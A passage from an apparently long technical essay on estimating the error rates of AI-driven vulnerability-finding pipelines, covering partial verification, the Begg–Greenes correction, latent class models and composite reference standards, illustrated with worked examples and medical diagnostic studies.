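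Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The true positive rate was 90.8% in May, 91.4% in September according to VulnCheck, and 94.2% in November. If the November totals include the May ones, the firms reviewed 4,476 findings in between and confirmed 95.7% of them. The newer models may have been more accurate, or the firms may have moved on to kinds of findings that are easier to confirm. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The share of candidates reviewed rose from 8% to 17% over the same period, but this raised the lower limit on raw precision only from 7.5% to 15.8%.

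### Reports that skip the review

According to the dashboard, the 3,225 findings sent to maintainers without the firms' review may contain false positives. Its count of "acknowledged" findings includes every report that got a reply, whatever the reply was, so it doesn't show how many were real. The dashboard also leaves out the maintainers' verdicts on the unreviewed reports, which could have helped show how many of those were real.

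Some evidence suggests that the unreviewed reports differ from the reviewed ones. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports in October. The November figure is lower because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, a change that did not lower the number of reports sent after outside review. If both figures count the same thing, about a third of the unreviewed reports were removed from the count, and most of those were probably duplicates. This is a reason not to treat the unreviewed findings as a random sample of the programme, but it isn't evidence of low precision, because a duplicate can still describe a real bug.

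OSS Scanner, the service behind the 45 curl reports, is likely to increase the unreviewed share. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2026, it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, quotes the announcement, which describes the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage", and argues that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, but that its value to maintainers depends on how much time they have.

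The service can avoid partial verification within a project, because a maintainer who works through every report, as Stenberg did for curl, verifies the whole batch. But the projects are not a random sample. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page limits the service to established, security-critical projects and recommends it for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so their code is probably cleaner than average. Combining the maintainers' verdicts with the firms' would also be differential verification on a large scale, since the firms count any real bug and maintainers apply their own threat models.

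### The Begg–Greenes correction

When reviewers check accepted and rejected findings at different rates, a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 can recover the harness's sensitivity and specificity. It works if reviewers pick findings at random within each group, because the share of true findings in each sample is then a fair estimate of the share in the whole group. The distortion comes only from combining the two samples as if reviewers had checked both groups at the same rate.

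Let *A* be the number of findings that the harness accepted and *R* the number it rejected. Let *u* be the share of true findings among the reviewed acceptances, and *v* the share among the reviewed rejections. The harness then accepted about *uA* true findings and rejected about *vR*, so

sensitivity = *uA* / (*uA* + *vR*)

It rejected about (1 − *v*)*R* false findings and accepted about (1 − *u*)*A*, so

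specificity = (1 − *v*)*R* / ((1 − *v*)*R* + (1 − *u*)*A*)

Raw precision is (*uA* + *vR*) / (*A* + *R*). Accepted precision is simply *u*, and needs no correction.

Suppose a harness accepts 800 findings and rejects 200. Reviewers read a random 400 of the accepted findings and confirm 346. They read only 20 of the rejected findings, also chosen at random, and find that 4 were true. Here *u* is 86.5% and *v* is 20%.

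| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, reviewed | 346 | 54 | 400 |
| Rejected, reviewed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Accepted, all (estimate) | 692 | 108 | 800 |
| Rejected, all (estimate) | 40 | 160 | 200 |

An analyst who uses only the reviewed findings gets a sensitivity of 98.9% (346 / 350) and a specificity of 22.9% (16 / 70). The corrected figures are 94.5% (692 / 732) and 59.7% (160 / 268). The uncorrected analysis slightly overstates how often the harness keeps true findings and greatly understates how often it rejects false ones. It also overstates raw precision, at 83% instead of 73%, because accepted findings make up 95% of the reviews but only 80% of the batch.

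Partial verification doesn't change the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the product of the two correct counts in the two-by-two table divided by the product of the two wrong ones. Reviewing half of one row and a tenth of the other shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio is 25.6 before and after the correction. This may explain why partial verification had little effect in two large comparisons of medical diagnostic studies cited by Pavlou and colleagues. It changed the odds ratio by factors of only 1.1 and 1.0, while differential verification raised it by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. They note that such a comparison can miss a bias that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

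### When the premise fails

Begg and Greenes's correction requires the unreviewed verdicts to be missing at random. In symbols, with *V* for being reviewed, *T* for the truth and *Y* for the harness's verdict,

P(*V* | *T*, *Y*) = P(*V* | *Y*)

Among findings with the same harness verdict, a true finding must be as likely to get a review as a false one. This condition allows reviewers to read most of the acceptances and hardly any rejections, but not to pick the rejections that look promising. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, stress that the data can't show whether such a condition holds. Judging that requires knowing how reviewers chose which findings to read.

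Suppose that 50 of the 200 rejected findings are rated high severity, and that 20 of these 50 and 20 of the other 150 are true. If reviewers check 20 rejected findings, all from the high-severity group, they will find about 8 true ones. The correction scales this up to 80 false rejections when there are only 40, which gives a sensitivity of 90% instead of 94.5%.

If reviewers checked a random sample of findings from each severity group, the analyst can apply the correction to each group separately and add up the estimated counts. The premise then has to hold only within each combination of verdict and severity. If reviewers checked none of the rejected minor findings, the analyst can only calculate bounds for that group.

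Using a weaker check for the rejected findings saves money, but it replaces partial verification with differential verification. Suppose experts judge the accepted findings, while an automated recheck judges all the rejected ones and recognises only 20 of the 40 true findings among them. Estimated sensitivity would be 692 / 712, or 97.2%, and estimated specificity 180 / 288, or 62.5%. Both are too high, which agrees with the general rule that Pavlou and colleagues give for a strong reference standard on positive results and a weaker one on negative results. Stahlmann and colleagues point out that other combinations of reference standards can bias the estimates in either direction.

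### How little twenty reviews show

The corrected sensitivity of 94.5% depends on four true findings in the reviewers' sample of rejected findings. If the sample had contained two true findings, the corrected sensitivity would have been 97%, and with eight it would have been 90%.

Broemeling gives a convenient way to calculate an interval. If every value of *v* was equally plausible beforehand, then after *s* true and *r* false findings, *v* follows a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *r* + 1. For 4 true and 16 false findings, *v* has a 95% chance of being between 8% and 42%, so the 200 rejected findings could include from 16 to 84 real vulnerabilities. Treating *u* and the acceptance rate the same way and combining all three gives intervals of 89% to 98% for sensitivity and 49% to 67% for specificity. Reviewing the other 400 accepted findings would barely change the interval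 for sensitivity, because almost all of its width comes from uncertainty about the rejected findings.

With no rejections reviewed, *v* could be anything from 0% to 100%. Sensitivity is then between 692 / 892, or 78%, and 100%. Specificity is between 0% and 65%, and raw precision is between 69% and 89%. These ranges leave out sampling error in the 692, so they are slightly too narrow. Many pipelines discard whatever the harness rejects, so their operators can state accepted precision with confidence but know very little about how many real vulnerabilities were discarded.

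Even a decent number of reviews can leave the harness's sensitivity uncertain when few of the rejected findings are real. In the first section's example, the harness rejected about 954 findings, of which 4.5 on average were real. A reviewer who reads 100 of them at random will most likely find no real ones. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or 29 real vulnerabilities among the 954. Since the harness accepted 85.5 real ones, the reviewer could conclude only that its sensitivity is at least 75%, when it is actually 95%. Raising that lower limit to 90% would take about 300 reviews without a single real finding, and with that many reviews the team would probably come across one.

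### Random review with known chances

The remedy is a two-phase design. The harness first judges every finding. People then review separate random samples of the accepted and rejected findings, and the team records each finding's chance of being picked. Because the team selected the findings this way, it knows that the human verdicts are missing at random. Stahlmann and colleagues mention such planned partial verification as a case in which the analyst can know why data are missing.

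Recording each finding's chance of selection lets the analyst use sampling weights, which count each reviewed finding as one divided by that chance. In the example, reviewers read half of the acceptances and a tenth of the rejections, so each reviewed acceptance stands for two and each reviewed rejection for ten. The 346 confirmed acceptances become 692 and the 4 true rejections become 40, as in the Begg–Greenes calculation. Weights are more flexible than that calculation because the chance of selection can also depend on severity, project or type of bug. The one firm requirement is that every finding has some chance of selection, because no weight can represent a group that reviewers never sample.

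A programme like Anthropic's could continue to send its most serious candidates to the firms, give each a weight of one in the estimate, and add a random sample of everything else. If the firms reviewed 400 random candidates from the 31,590 still unreviewed, the margin of error on raw precision for all 37,966 would be at most about 4 percentage points either way. The reviews done so far only place raw precision between 15.8% and 99.0%. The sample would add 6% to the firms' work so far and delay some urgent reviews, which is presumably why programmes under pressure don't do this.

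How to divide a fixed number of reviews depends on what the team wants to know. For raw precision, the best number of reviews in a group is proportional to

(number of findings in the group) × √(*t*(1 − *t*))

where *t* is the share of true findings in the group. Groups deserve more attention if they are large or if their findings are close to a coin toss. For the example's 420 reviews, this means about 325 acceptances and 95 rejections. The team doesn't know *t* in advance, but a rough guess or a small pilot sample is good enough. The table gives the expected results for three ways of dividing the same 420 reviews:

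| Accepted reviewed | Rejected reviewed | Sensitivity, 95% interval | Specificity, 95% interval | Margin on raw precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 89% to 98% | 49% to 67% | ±4.7 points |
| 325 | 95 | 92% to 96% | 51% to 67% | ±3.8 points |
| 220 | 200 | 93% to 96% | 50% to 68% | ±4.1 points |

Moving 75 reviews from acceptances to rejections improves all three estimates. Moving more improves the sensitivity estimate a little further but makes the others somewhat less precise. A team that cares mainly about lost vulnerabilities should review every rejection in a batch of this size.

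When the rejected pile is much larger, it helps to focus the checks on findings that are more likely to have been wrongly rejected. A harness's logs usually give some indication of which ones these are. A PoC that timed out, or that crashed both the vulnerable and the patched program, is more likely to belong to a true finding than one that called a nonexistent function. The team can sample the likelier cases heavily and the others lightly, as long as it weights each checked finding by the inverse of its probability of being sampled. A single true finding in the lightly sampled group then counts for many, however, and can change the estimate sharply.

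### A heart disease study as a model

Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026) followed this design closely in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*. They examined a school programme in Uganda that screens for rheumatic heart disease, damage to the heart valves that can follow a childhood infection. Nurses screened 11,198 children with handheld ultrasound devices. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart ultrasound on the same day, and so did 3,301 children drawn at random, within age groups, from the 10,658 eligible children who screened negative.

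A panel of seven experts judged the full ultrasounds without knowing the nurses' results. At least two experts read each one, and another settled disagreements. After the exclusion of 21 children with other heart conditions, the results were:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Screened positive | 98 | 405 |
| Screened negative, sampled | 24 | 3,275 |

The uncorrected table gives a sensitivity of 80.3% and a specificity of 89.0%. After the researchers corrected for the unverified children, sensitivity fell to 60.0% and specificity rose to 96.3%. The share of positive screens that were correct stayed at 19.5% because every child who screened positive had the full ultrasound.

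The naive estimate of sensitivity is wrong, and its confidence interval is too narrow. The 95% interval runs from 72% to 87%, which excludes the corrected estimate. The corrected interval, 47% to 74%, is about twice as wide. Its width depends on the number of missed cases found, and over three thousand reviews of negative screens found only 24.

The researchers used multiple imputation instead of the basic Begg–Greenes formula. They predicted each missing verdict from the child's screening result, age, sex, weight and school class, repeated this many times with random variation, and combined the results. A single weight for all negative screens, 10,656 / 3,299 or 3.23, would turn the 24 missed cases into about 78 and give a sensitivity of 56%. But the researchers had chosen the sample to match the ages of the children who screened positive, so the unsampled children were younger, with an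 average age of 10.8 against 12.0. If younger children have the disease less often, a single weight overestimates the number of missed cases. Separate weights for each age group would correct most of this. Stahlmann and colleagues report that multiple imputation is also more robust than correction formulas in small samples, or when many verdicts are missing.

Several features of the study also apply to an audit of a harness. The reviewers should receive accepted and rejected findings in mixed order, without the harness's verdict. Pavlou and colleagues warn that someone who knows a test was positive may search harder for signs of disease, and a reviewer who knows that a finding passed may likewise search harder for the bug. The study did the ultrasound on the same day as the screening. For the same reason, reviewers should check the version of the code that the model saw, because a patch or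 an unrelated change could alter the answer. The audit should also examine which cases the harness missed. In Uganda, 20 of the 24 missed cases were at the earliest stage of the disease, compared with 55 of the 98 detected ones. None of the missed cases was advanced, but the screening detected only two advanced cases, so this is weak evidence that it rarely misses them. Similarly, if an audit finds no severe vulnerabilities among the rejected findings, but the harness accepted only a handful of severe ones, this is weak evidence that the harness rarely rejects them.

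The study's four nurses had raw sensitivities ranging from 67% to 100%, but the researchers couldn't correct these figures because nobody had recorded which nurse screened the children who never had the full ultrasound. To estimate error rates for each model, harness version or type of bug, a team has to record those details for every finding, including the ones nobody reviews.

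## Estimating error rates without a gold standard

The methods in the last two sections treat an expert's verdict as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right, "at least relative to junior students", biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. A latent class model instead treats the truth as unobserved, or latent, and every check as fallible, including the human one. It estimates the error rates from how often the checks agree. If two checks make their mistakes independently, any agreement beyond chance comes from both responding to whether a finding is real.

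### Three checks on one batch

Suppose a sanitizer, a language-model judge and a human reviewer each accept or reject the same 1,000 findings, of which 400 are real. The sanitizer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the judge 90% and 70%, and the reviewer 90% and 90%. If they err independently, these are the average results:

| Sanitizer | Judge | Reviewer | Findings | Real ones among them |
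|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 261 | 259.2 |
| Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | 45 | 28.8 |
| Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | 33 | 28.8 |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 41 | 3.2 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | 81 | 64.8 |
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 153 | 7.2 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | 45 | 7.2 |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 341 | 0.8 |

An analyst doesn't see the last column and has to infer it from the one before. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, give the probability of any pattern of verdicts. Let *y*ₖ be 1 if check *k* accepts a finding and 0 if it rejects it. Then

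P(*y*₁, *y*₂, …) = π × ∏ *Se*ₖ^*y*ₖ (1 − *Se*ₖ)^(1 − *y*ₖ) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − *Sp*ₖ)^*y*ₖ *Sp*ₖ^(1 − *y*ₖ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the checks. For the second row of the table, this is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 for the real findings plus 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 for the false ones, or 0.045. The likelihood of the whole batch is the product of these probabilities over all 1,000 findings. The estimates are the values of π and the error rates that make the likelihood as large as possible.

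The seven unknowns are π, three sensitivities and three specificities. The eight counts must add up to 1,000, so only seven of them are free to vary, which is just enough to determine the seven unknowns.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the equations for three checks directly, which makes the source of the estimates easier to see. The sanitizer and the judge both accept 30.6% of findings. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 38% × 54%, or 20.5%. The excess of about 10 percentage points equals π(1 − π)*J*₁*J*₂, where *J* is Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Each pair of checks has such an excess, and multiplying the sanitizer's two excesses and dividing by the one between the judge and the reviewer leaves π(1 − π)*J*₁². A check therefore looks accurate if it agrees strongly with the others relative to how strongly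 they agree with each other. The estimate of π depends only on how the association among all three checks compares with the associations between pairs. Pepe and Janes write that they have no intuitive explanation for this dependence.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 60% of findings are true and every check is worse than guessing. The analyst has to rule it out by assuming the checks are better than guessing.

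With only the sanitizer and the judge, there are five unknowns and three free counts. Both accept 306 findings, the sanitizer alone accepts 74, the judge alone accepts 234, and neither accepts the other 386. The original values, with 40% of findings true, fit these counts perfectly. A quite different set of values fits them just as well. In that set, 60% of findings are true, the sanitizer never accepts a false finding but misses 37% of the true ones, and the judge has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 86%. Collecting more findings would not help us choose between the two sets.

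### Two checks on two codebases

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with two checks by applying both to two populations in which the target condition is not equally common. For vulnerability findings, these could be findings from a neglected codebase and from a well-audited one. Each population supplies three free counts, for a total of six. If the checks have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two values of π. In general, *R* checks on *S* populations give (2^*R* − 1) × *S* free counts for 2*R* + *S* unknowns. The populations must differ in π, because otherwise the second set of counts only repeats the first.

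Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used data from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also applied both tests to 362 patients with infections confirmed by laboratory culture, of whom the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates agree closely with these results, although the culture-confirmed patients probably overlap with the sanatorium group, and the comparison covers only missed cases, not false alarms.

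The method needs equal error rates in both populations, which *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists among its basic assumptions. Software projects can easily violate this. Suppose 20% of the findings in one codebase are true and 60% in another, and the sanitizer and judge have the same error rates as before, with one exception. The second codebase has more logic flaws, so the sanitizer's sensitivity there is 50% instead of 80%. Hui and Walter's method then gives these results:

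| | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| True findings, first codebase | 20% | 41% |
| True findings, second codebase | 60% | 71% |
| Sanitizer sensitivity | 80% and 50% | 44% |
| Judge specificity | 70% | 92% |

A difference between the codebases in just one error rate doubles the estimated precision in the first codebase and makes a mediocre judge look excellent. The sanitizer's estimated sensitivity is lower than its actual value in either codebase. Nothing would alert the analyst, because six unknowns can fit six counts exactly even when the assumption of equal error rates is false.

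### Fitting the model

Larger sets of checks usually have no direct solution. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe a general method, which they developed for errors in patient records. The algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability that each finding is true.
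2. Use those probabilities in place of the truth to recalculate π and the error rates.

For the table of three checks, suppose the first guess is that half of the findings are true and that every check has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. A finding then has a 98% chance of being true if all three checks accept it, 80% if two do, 20% if one does and 2% if none does. Adding up these probabilities over the batch gives an estimated 437 true findings. The sanitizer accepted about 328 of them, so its estimated sensitivity becomes 75%. The judge's sensitivity becomes 89% and the reviewer's 82%. The estimated specificities become 91% for the sanitizer, 73% for the judge and 89% for the reviewer.

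In the next round, an acceptance by the judge alone counts for less, because the judge now appears to accept more false findings than the others. After many rounds the estimates settle at the original values, with 40% of findings true. A real batch would add sampling error. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It also estimates the probability that each finding is true, which helps in deciding what to read next. A finding that the judge and reviewer accept and the sanitizer rejects has an 80% chance of being true, compared with 5% for one that only the judge accepts.

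A Bayesian version adds prior distributions, which express what the analyst believes about the unknowns before seeing the data. According to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, these beliefs may come from experts or earlier studies. When the data determine all the unknowns, the influence of the prior fades as the batch grows. With two checks on one batch, the data leave two unknowns undetermined, so their values must come from the prior. If an analyst were certain that the sanitizer had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 100%, the estimated share of true findings would be 47.5% instead of 40%, and adding more findings would not change that.

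### When checks make the same mistakes

In their basic form, all of these methods assume conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a finding is true, one check's verdict gives no further information about another's. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests violate this assumption. They may measure the same substance, or they may all work better on severe cases.

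Both reasons have counterparts in software. All three checks can easily confirm a flaw that crashes the program every time. A faulty fuzz driver can lead all three to confirm a false finding, because the judge uses the sanitizer's report as evidence and the reviewer can reproduce the crash.

When all the checks make the same mistakes, the model cannot detect any of them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 findings are real, and three checks all accept these 500 and the same 150 false findings, and reject the other 350. The model assumes that the checks err independently, in which case they would never disagree only if they were always right (or, in the mirror-image solution, always wrong). It therefore estimates that 65% of findings are real and that all three checks are perfect. In fact, 50% are real, and each check has a specificity of 70%. Adding a fourth check with the same mistakes would not change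 the estimates, and neither would adding another million findings.

Pepe and Janes give a real example that is less extreme. Three hearing tests on 666 people had been compared with a gold standard, so they could hide the gold standard from the model and see how well it did:

| | Latent class estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1, sensitivity and specificity | 84% and 87% | 66% and 60% |
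| Test 2, sensitivity and specificity | 76% and 87% | 63% and 64% |
| Test 3, sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 69% | 75% and 46% |

Because the tests tended to make the same mistakes, the model rated them as accurate when they were poor. It estimated that people who tested negative on all three had less than a 1% chance of impaired hearing, but 23% of them had it. For two of the tests, the share of positive results (51% and 47%) would have been a better estimate of how common impairment was than the model's.

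Pepe and Janes needed the gold standard to show that the errors were dependent. Three tests provide just enough information to estimate the seven unknowns, leaving none to test the assumption that the errors are independent.

### Judges built on the same model

Using several language-model judges is cheap, but their errors are unlikely to be independent. Replace the sanitizer in the earlier example with a second copy of the judge, and suppose for simplicity that the two copies always agree. The latent class model then takes their shared opinion as the truth:

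| | Actual | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True findings | 40% | 54% |
| Each judge, sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 70% | 100% and 100% |
| Human reviewer, sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 90% | 63% and 83% |

The reviewer is the best of the three checks but comes out as the worst, because the model counts every disagreement with the two judges as the reviewer's mistake. Using the reviewer's acceptance rate alone would have given 42%, which is nearly right.

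When the judge and the finder share a model, whatever in the code misled the finder into reporting a false finding may well mislead the judge too. The false findings in the batch are then the ones that this model is worst at rejecting. Unanimity among models can therefore be very weak evidence that a flaw is real, as when more than 80 agents endorsed the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw.

Judges from different developers can share mistakes too. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with a usable answer agreed on one that differed from the official answer. A language-model verifier checked 998 of these against authoritative sources and found the official answer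 right in 653 cases, which means at least half of the models with a usable answer had made the same mistake. People who rechecked 50 of the verifier's decisions confirmed 46. The evidence is indirect because the models were answering exam questions, not judging vulnerability findings.

This problem particularly affects weak judges. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can distinguish vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. With a plain prompt, the 12 models tested, from AWS and other developers, wrongly flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. Claude Opus 4.8 had a *J* of about 0.04 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 0.08. Since half of the samples are vulnerable, the accuracy of these two models would lead them to jointly accept only about 8 more samples per 10,000 than they would by chance. Even a slight tendency to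 make the same mistakes would add more agreement than that, and a latent class model would wrongly attribute it to accuracy. These error rates are higher than in ordinary use because AWS kept only samples that leading models found hard.

Asking one judge several times has the same weakness. AWS observes that extra passes "re-sample the same judgment" and can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Checks that look for different things

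A latent class model also assumes that all the checks test for the same thing (the target condition), an assumption Menten and Lesaffre call critical. Suppose a sanitizer and a judge had both accepted exactly the 41 real bugs among the 45 November reports to curl, while the maintainers accepted only the five vulnerabilities. The model would estimate a precision of 91% for the reports and a sensitivity of 12% for the maintainers, even though the maintainers may have made no mistakes, since they were checking for vulnerabilities rather than bugs.

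The model has no definition of a "true" finding, so it divides the findings in whatever way best explains the agreement among the checks. Here two checks test for real bugs and only one tests for vulnerabilities, so the model separates real bugs from the rest rather than vulnerabilities from the rest. Pepe and Janes raise a similar objection in medicine, that the accuracy of a test isn't well defined if nobody has defined the disease.

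### The critics and the replies

The best-known criticism is Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). By then, statisticians had begun adding terms to the model that allow checks to err together. Albert and Dodd found that the estimates depend heavily on which form of dependence the analyst assumes, and that the data can rarely show which form is right. Several models may fit equally well but give quite different error rates.

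Pepe and Janes cautioned strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests. They argued that no one can endorse its results as scientific, because some assumptions remain untestable no matter how many tests are used. Their published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Janes and Pepe, 2007), is milder. In it, they ask analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. For AI vulnerability findings, that would mean explaining what each check looks at and which mistakes it could share with the others.

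Defenders of latent class models point out that the alternative, treating an imperfect test as a gold standard, may be worse. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence gave biased estimates, but these were still much better than the estimates from treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. This isn't always true, since in the example with two identical judges, using the human reviewer as the gold standard would have worked better than using the model. The simulations also support allowing for dependence among true cases even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

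The data can reveal only a limited amount of dependence between checks. Four checks give 15 free counts for nine unknowns, which leaves six for estimating dependence. But there are 12 possible dependence terms, because four checks form six pairs and each pair can be dependent among true findings, among false ones, or both. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that it is usually very hard to tell two common forms of dependence apart with ten tests or fewer. One response is to use priors that keep each dependence term close to zero unless the data clearly show otherwise, which Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tried in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

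A more convincing remedy is to obtain the truth for some of the cases. The NIH, the US medical research agency, describes a follow-up paper in which Albert and Dodd added gold standard results for a small share of cases. The estimates were then much less sensitive to the assumed form of dependence between the tests. In the example where three checks share 150 mistakes, examining 20 randomly chosen acceptances without error would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false finding, which is enough to refute the model's estimate that the checks are perfect.

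If nobody can supply the truth, an analyst can at least repeat the calculation under different assumptions. Take the same example, and suppose that the checks accept every true finding. The estimate then depends on the share of false findings that fool all three:

| False findings that all three checks accept | Estimated share of true findings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% (the actual value) | 50% |
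| 40% | 42% |

All five rows fit the verdicts equally well. Publishing the range would be more honest than publishing 65%, though someone still has to decide which row the range should end at.

### Composite standards and the tuberculosis survey

A simpler alternative combines several checks by a fixed rule and treats the result as the truth. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this a composite reference standard, and note that it should leave out the test under evaluation. To evaluate the judge in the first example, a team could combine the sanitizer and the reviewer:

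| A finding counts as true if | Share counted as true | Sensitivity of the rule | Specificity of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either accepts it | 51% | 98% | 81% |
| Both accept it | 29% | 72% | 99% |

The actual share is 40%, so one rule overstates it and the other understates it. These figures assume independent errors. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that requiring two tests to be positive improves specificity less if they tend to raise the same false alarms. If the reviewer accepted exactly the false findings that the sanitizer accepted, requiring both to accept a finding would leave specificity at 90%.

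*Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) compared a composite standard with latent class models on a survey of 9,869 people in rural South Africa. The survey's problem closely resembles that of a harness with selective review. Only people with symptoms or an abnormal chest X-ray qualified for laboratory tests of their sputum, and some who qualified were never tested, so half of the participants had no laboratory result. The two laboratory tests, a genetic test and a culture, also miss many cases.

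The researchers' model treated all the checks as fallible: symptoms, a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, a computer's reading and the two laboratory tests. It filled in the missing laboratory results in the same calculation. It also allowed for errors shared by the two readings of the same X-ray and by the two tests of the same sputum. The researchers used priors under which the laboratory tests rarely give false positives.

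To see whether this works, the researchers simulated 100 similar surveys in which they knew the truth. The composite standard counted anyone with at least one positive laboratory test as a case:

| | Truth | Composite, tested people only | Composite, untested counted as negative | Latent class model with missing results filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
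| Sensitivity of symptoms | 19.8% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Sensitivity of radiologist | 66.0% | 57.6% | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| Sensitivity of computer reading | 86.9% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 82.9% |
| Specificity of computer reading | 70.0% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 70.0% |

The estimates in the last column allow for possible differences between untested and tested people. Leaving out the untested people doubled the estimated prevalence. Counting them as negative gave the right prevalence, probably because missed cases and false positives happened to cancel out. In further simulations, this method underestimated prevalence once the true figure reached 3%. The latent class model came closer on the two X-ray readings but did worse on symptoms.

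The test also favoured the model, which allowed for dependence between the same checks that the researchers had made dependent in the simulation. Even so, the model's estimate was too low for people who qualified for the laboratory tests but didn't take them. Their actual prevalence was 2.7%, just above the model's 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.6%.

In the real survey, both the composite standard (with untested people counted as negative) and this model put the prevalence at 0.7%. The model also estimated that each laboratory test missed more than a third of cases. A composite standard can't give this estimate because it assumes that the two tests combined are never wrong.

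To use the same design for findings, a team would run the sanitizer and the judge on every finding and have people review only those that at least one of the two checks accepted. The model would estimate the missing human verdicts. These estimates would rest largely on assumptions, so it is still worth having people review a random sample of the findings that both checks rejected.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

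People often try to save effort by examining only the cases on which two checks disagree. They use an extra test, the resolver, to decide those cases and accept the rest as correct. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this discrepancy analysis and report that experts generally advise against it because it gives biased results.

Its effect is easiest to see with a useless resolver. When the sanitizer from the first example is the reference standard, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 62%. If a coin toss then settles each of their 308 disagreements, the judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 92% and its specificity to 78%, both higher than the actual 90% and 70%. Every disagreement already counted as an error by the judge, so a new verdict could only leave the error count unchanged or lower it. Cases where the judge and the sanitizer were both wrong are not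 rechecked, so they still count as correct.

A perfect resolver would do better here, giving 92% and 73%. But it wouldn't help in the example where three checks share 150 mistakes, because there are no disagreements for it to examine.

Expert panels often work in the same way. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three senior physicians independently diagnosed intensive care patients to create a gold standard for scoring language models. When all three agreed, their diagnosis became the gold standard, and only disputed cases went to a wider group of specialists. The physicians agreed well on the main diagnosis, which makes careless individual errors less likely but can't rule out errors that all three made because they used the same records or had similar training.

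The audit by Berriche and colleagues shows the value and limits of re-checking disagreements. Of the 998 flagged questions that the verifier checked, 238 had a wrong official answer, so the method is good at finding mistakes. The researchers rightly warn that this 23.8% isn't the benchmarks' error rate. A wrong official answer that most of the models also gave would never have been flagged. One benchmark, CyberMetric, had no flagged questions, which could mean that its answers are all correct or that the models share its mistakes. Correcting only these 238 answers would also favour the models, since at least half of them would gain a point on each question.

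For Deception Benchmark, AWS has several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's verdicts, and sends any disagreement to further review. If the dispute remains, AWS leaves the label unchanged and moves the sample to a pool that doesn't count towards the score. This keeps mistaken corrections out of the scored set and avoids shifting the labels towards the reviewers' opinion.

However, removing samples can make checks look more accurate than they are. In the first example, keeping only the findings on which all three checks agree would leave 602 of the 1,000. Fewer than three of these would have a wrong label, but all three checks would score 100% on them, and a new judge that resembled the old one would also score higher than on the full batch. If the checks made the same mistakes, the wrong labels would stay in.

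Finding shared mistakes requires reviewing undisputed cases too, as Ding and Wu did in their CyberGym audit. AWS had people review 100 randomly chosen samples from the scored set, and they found no wrong labels. Because they reviewed only 100, up to about 3% of the 9,695 scored samples, or roughly 290, could still have wrong labels.

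## Estimating how many vulnerabilities were missed
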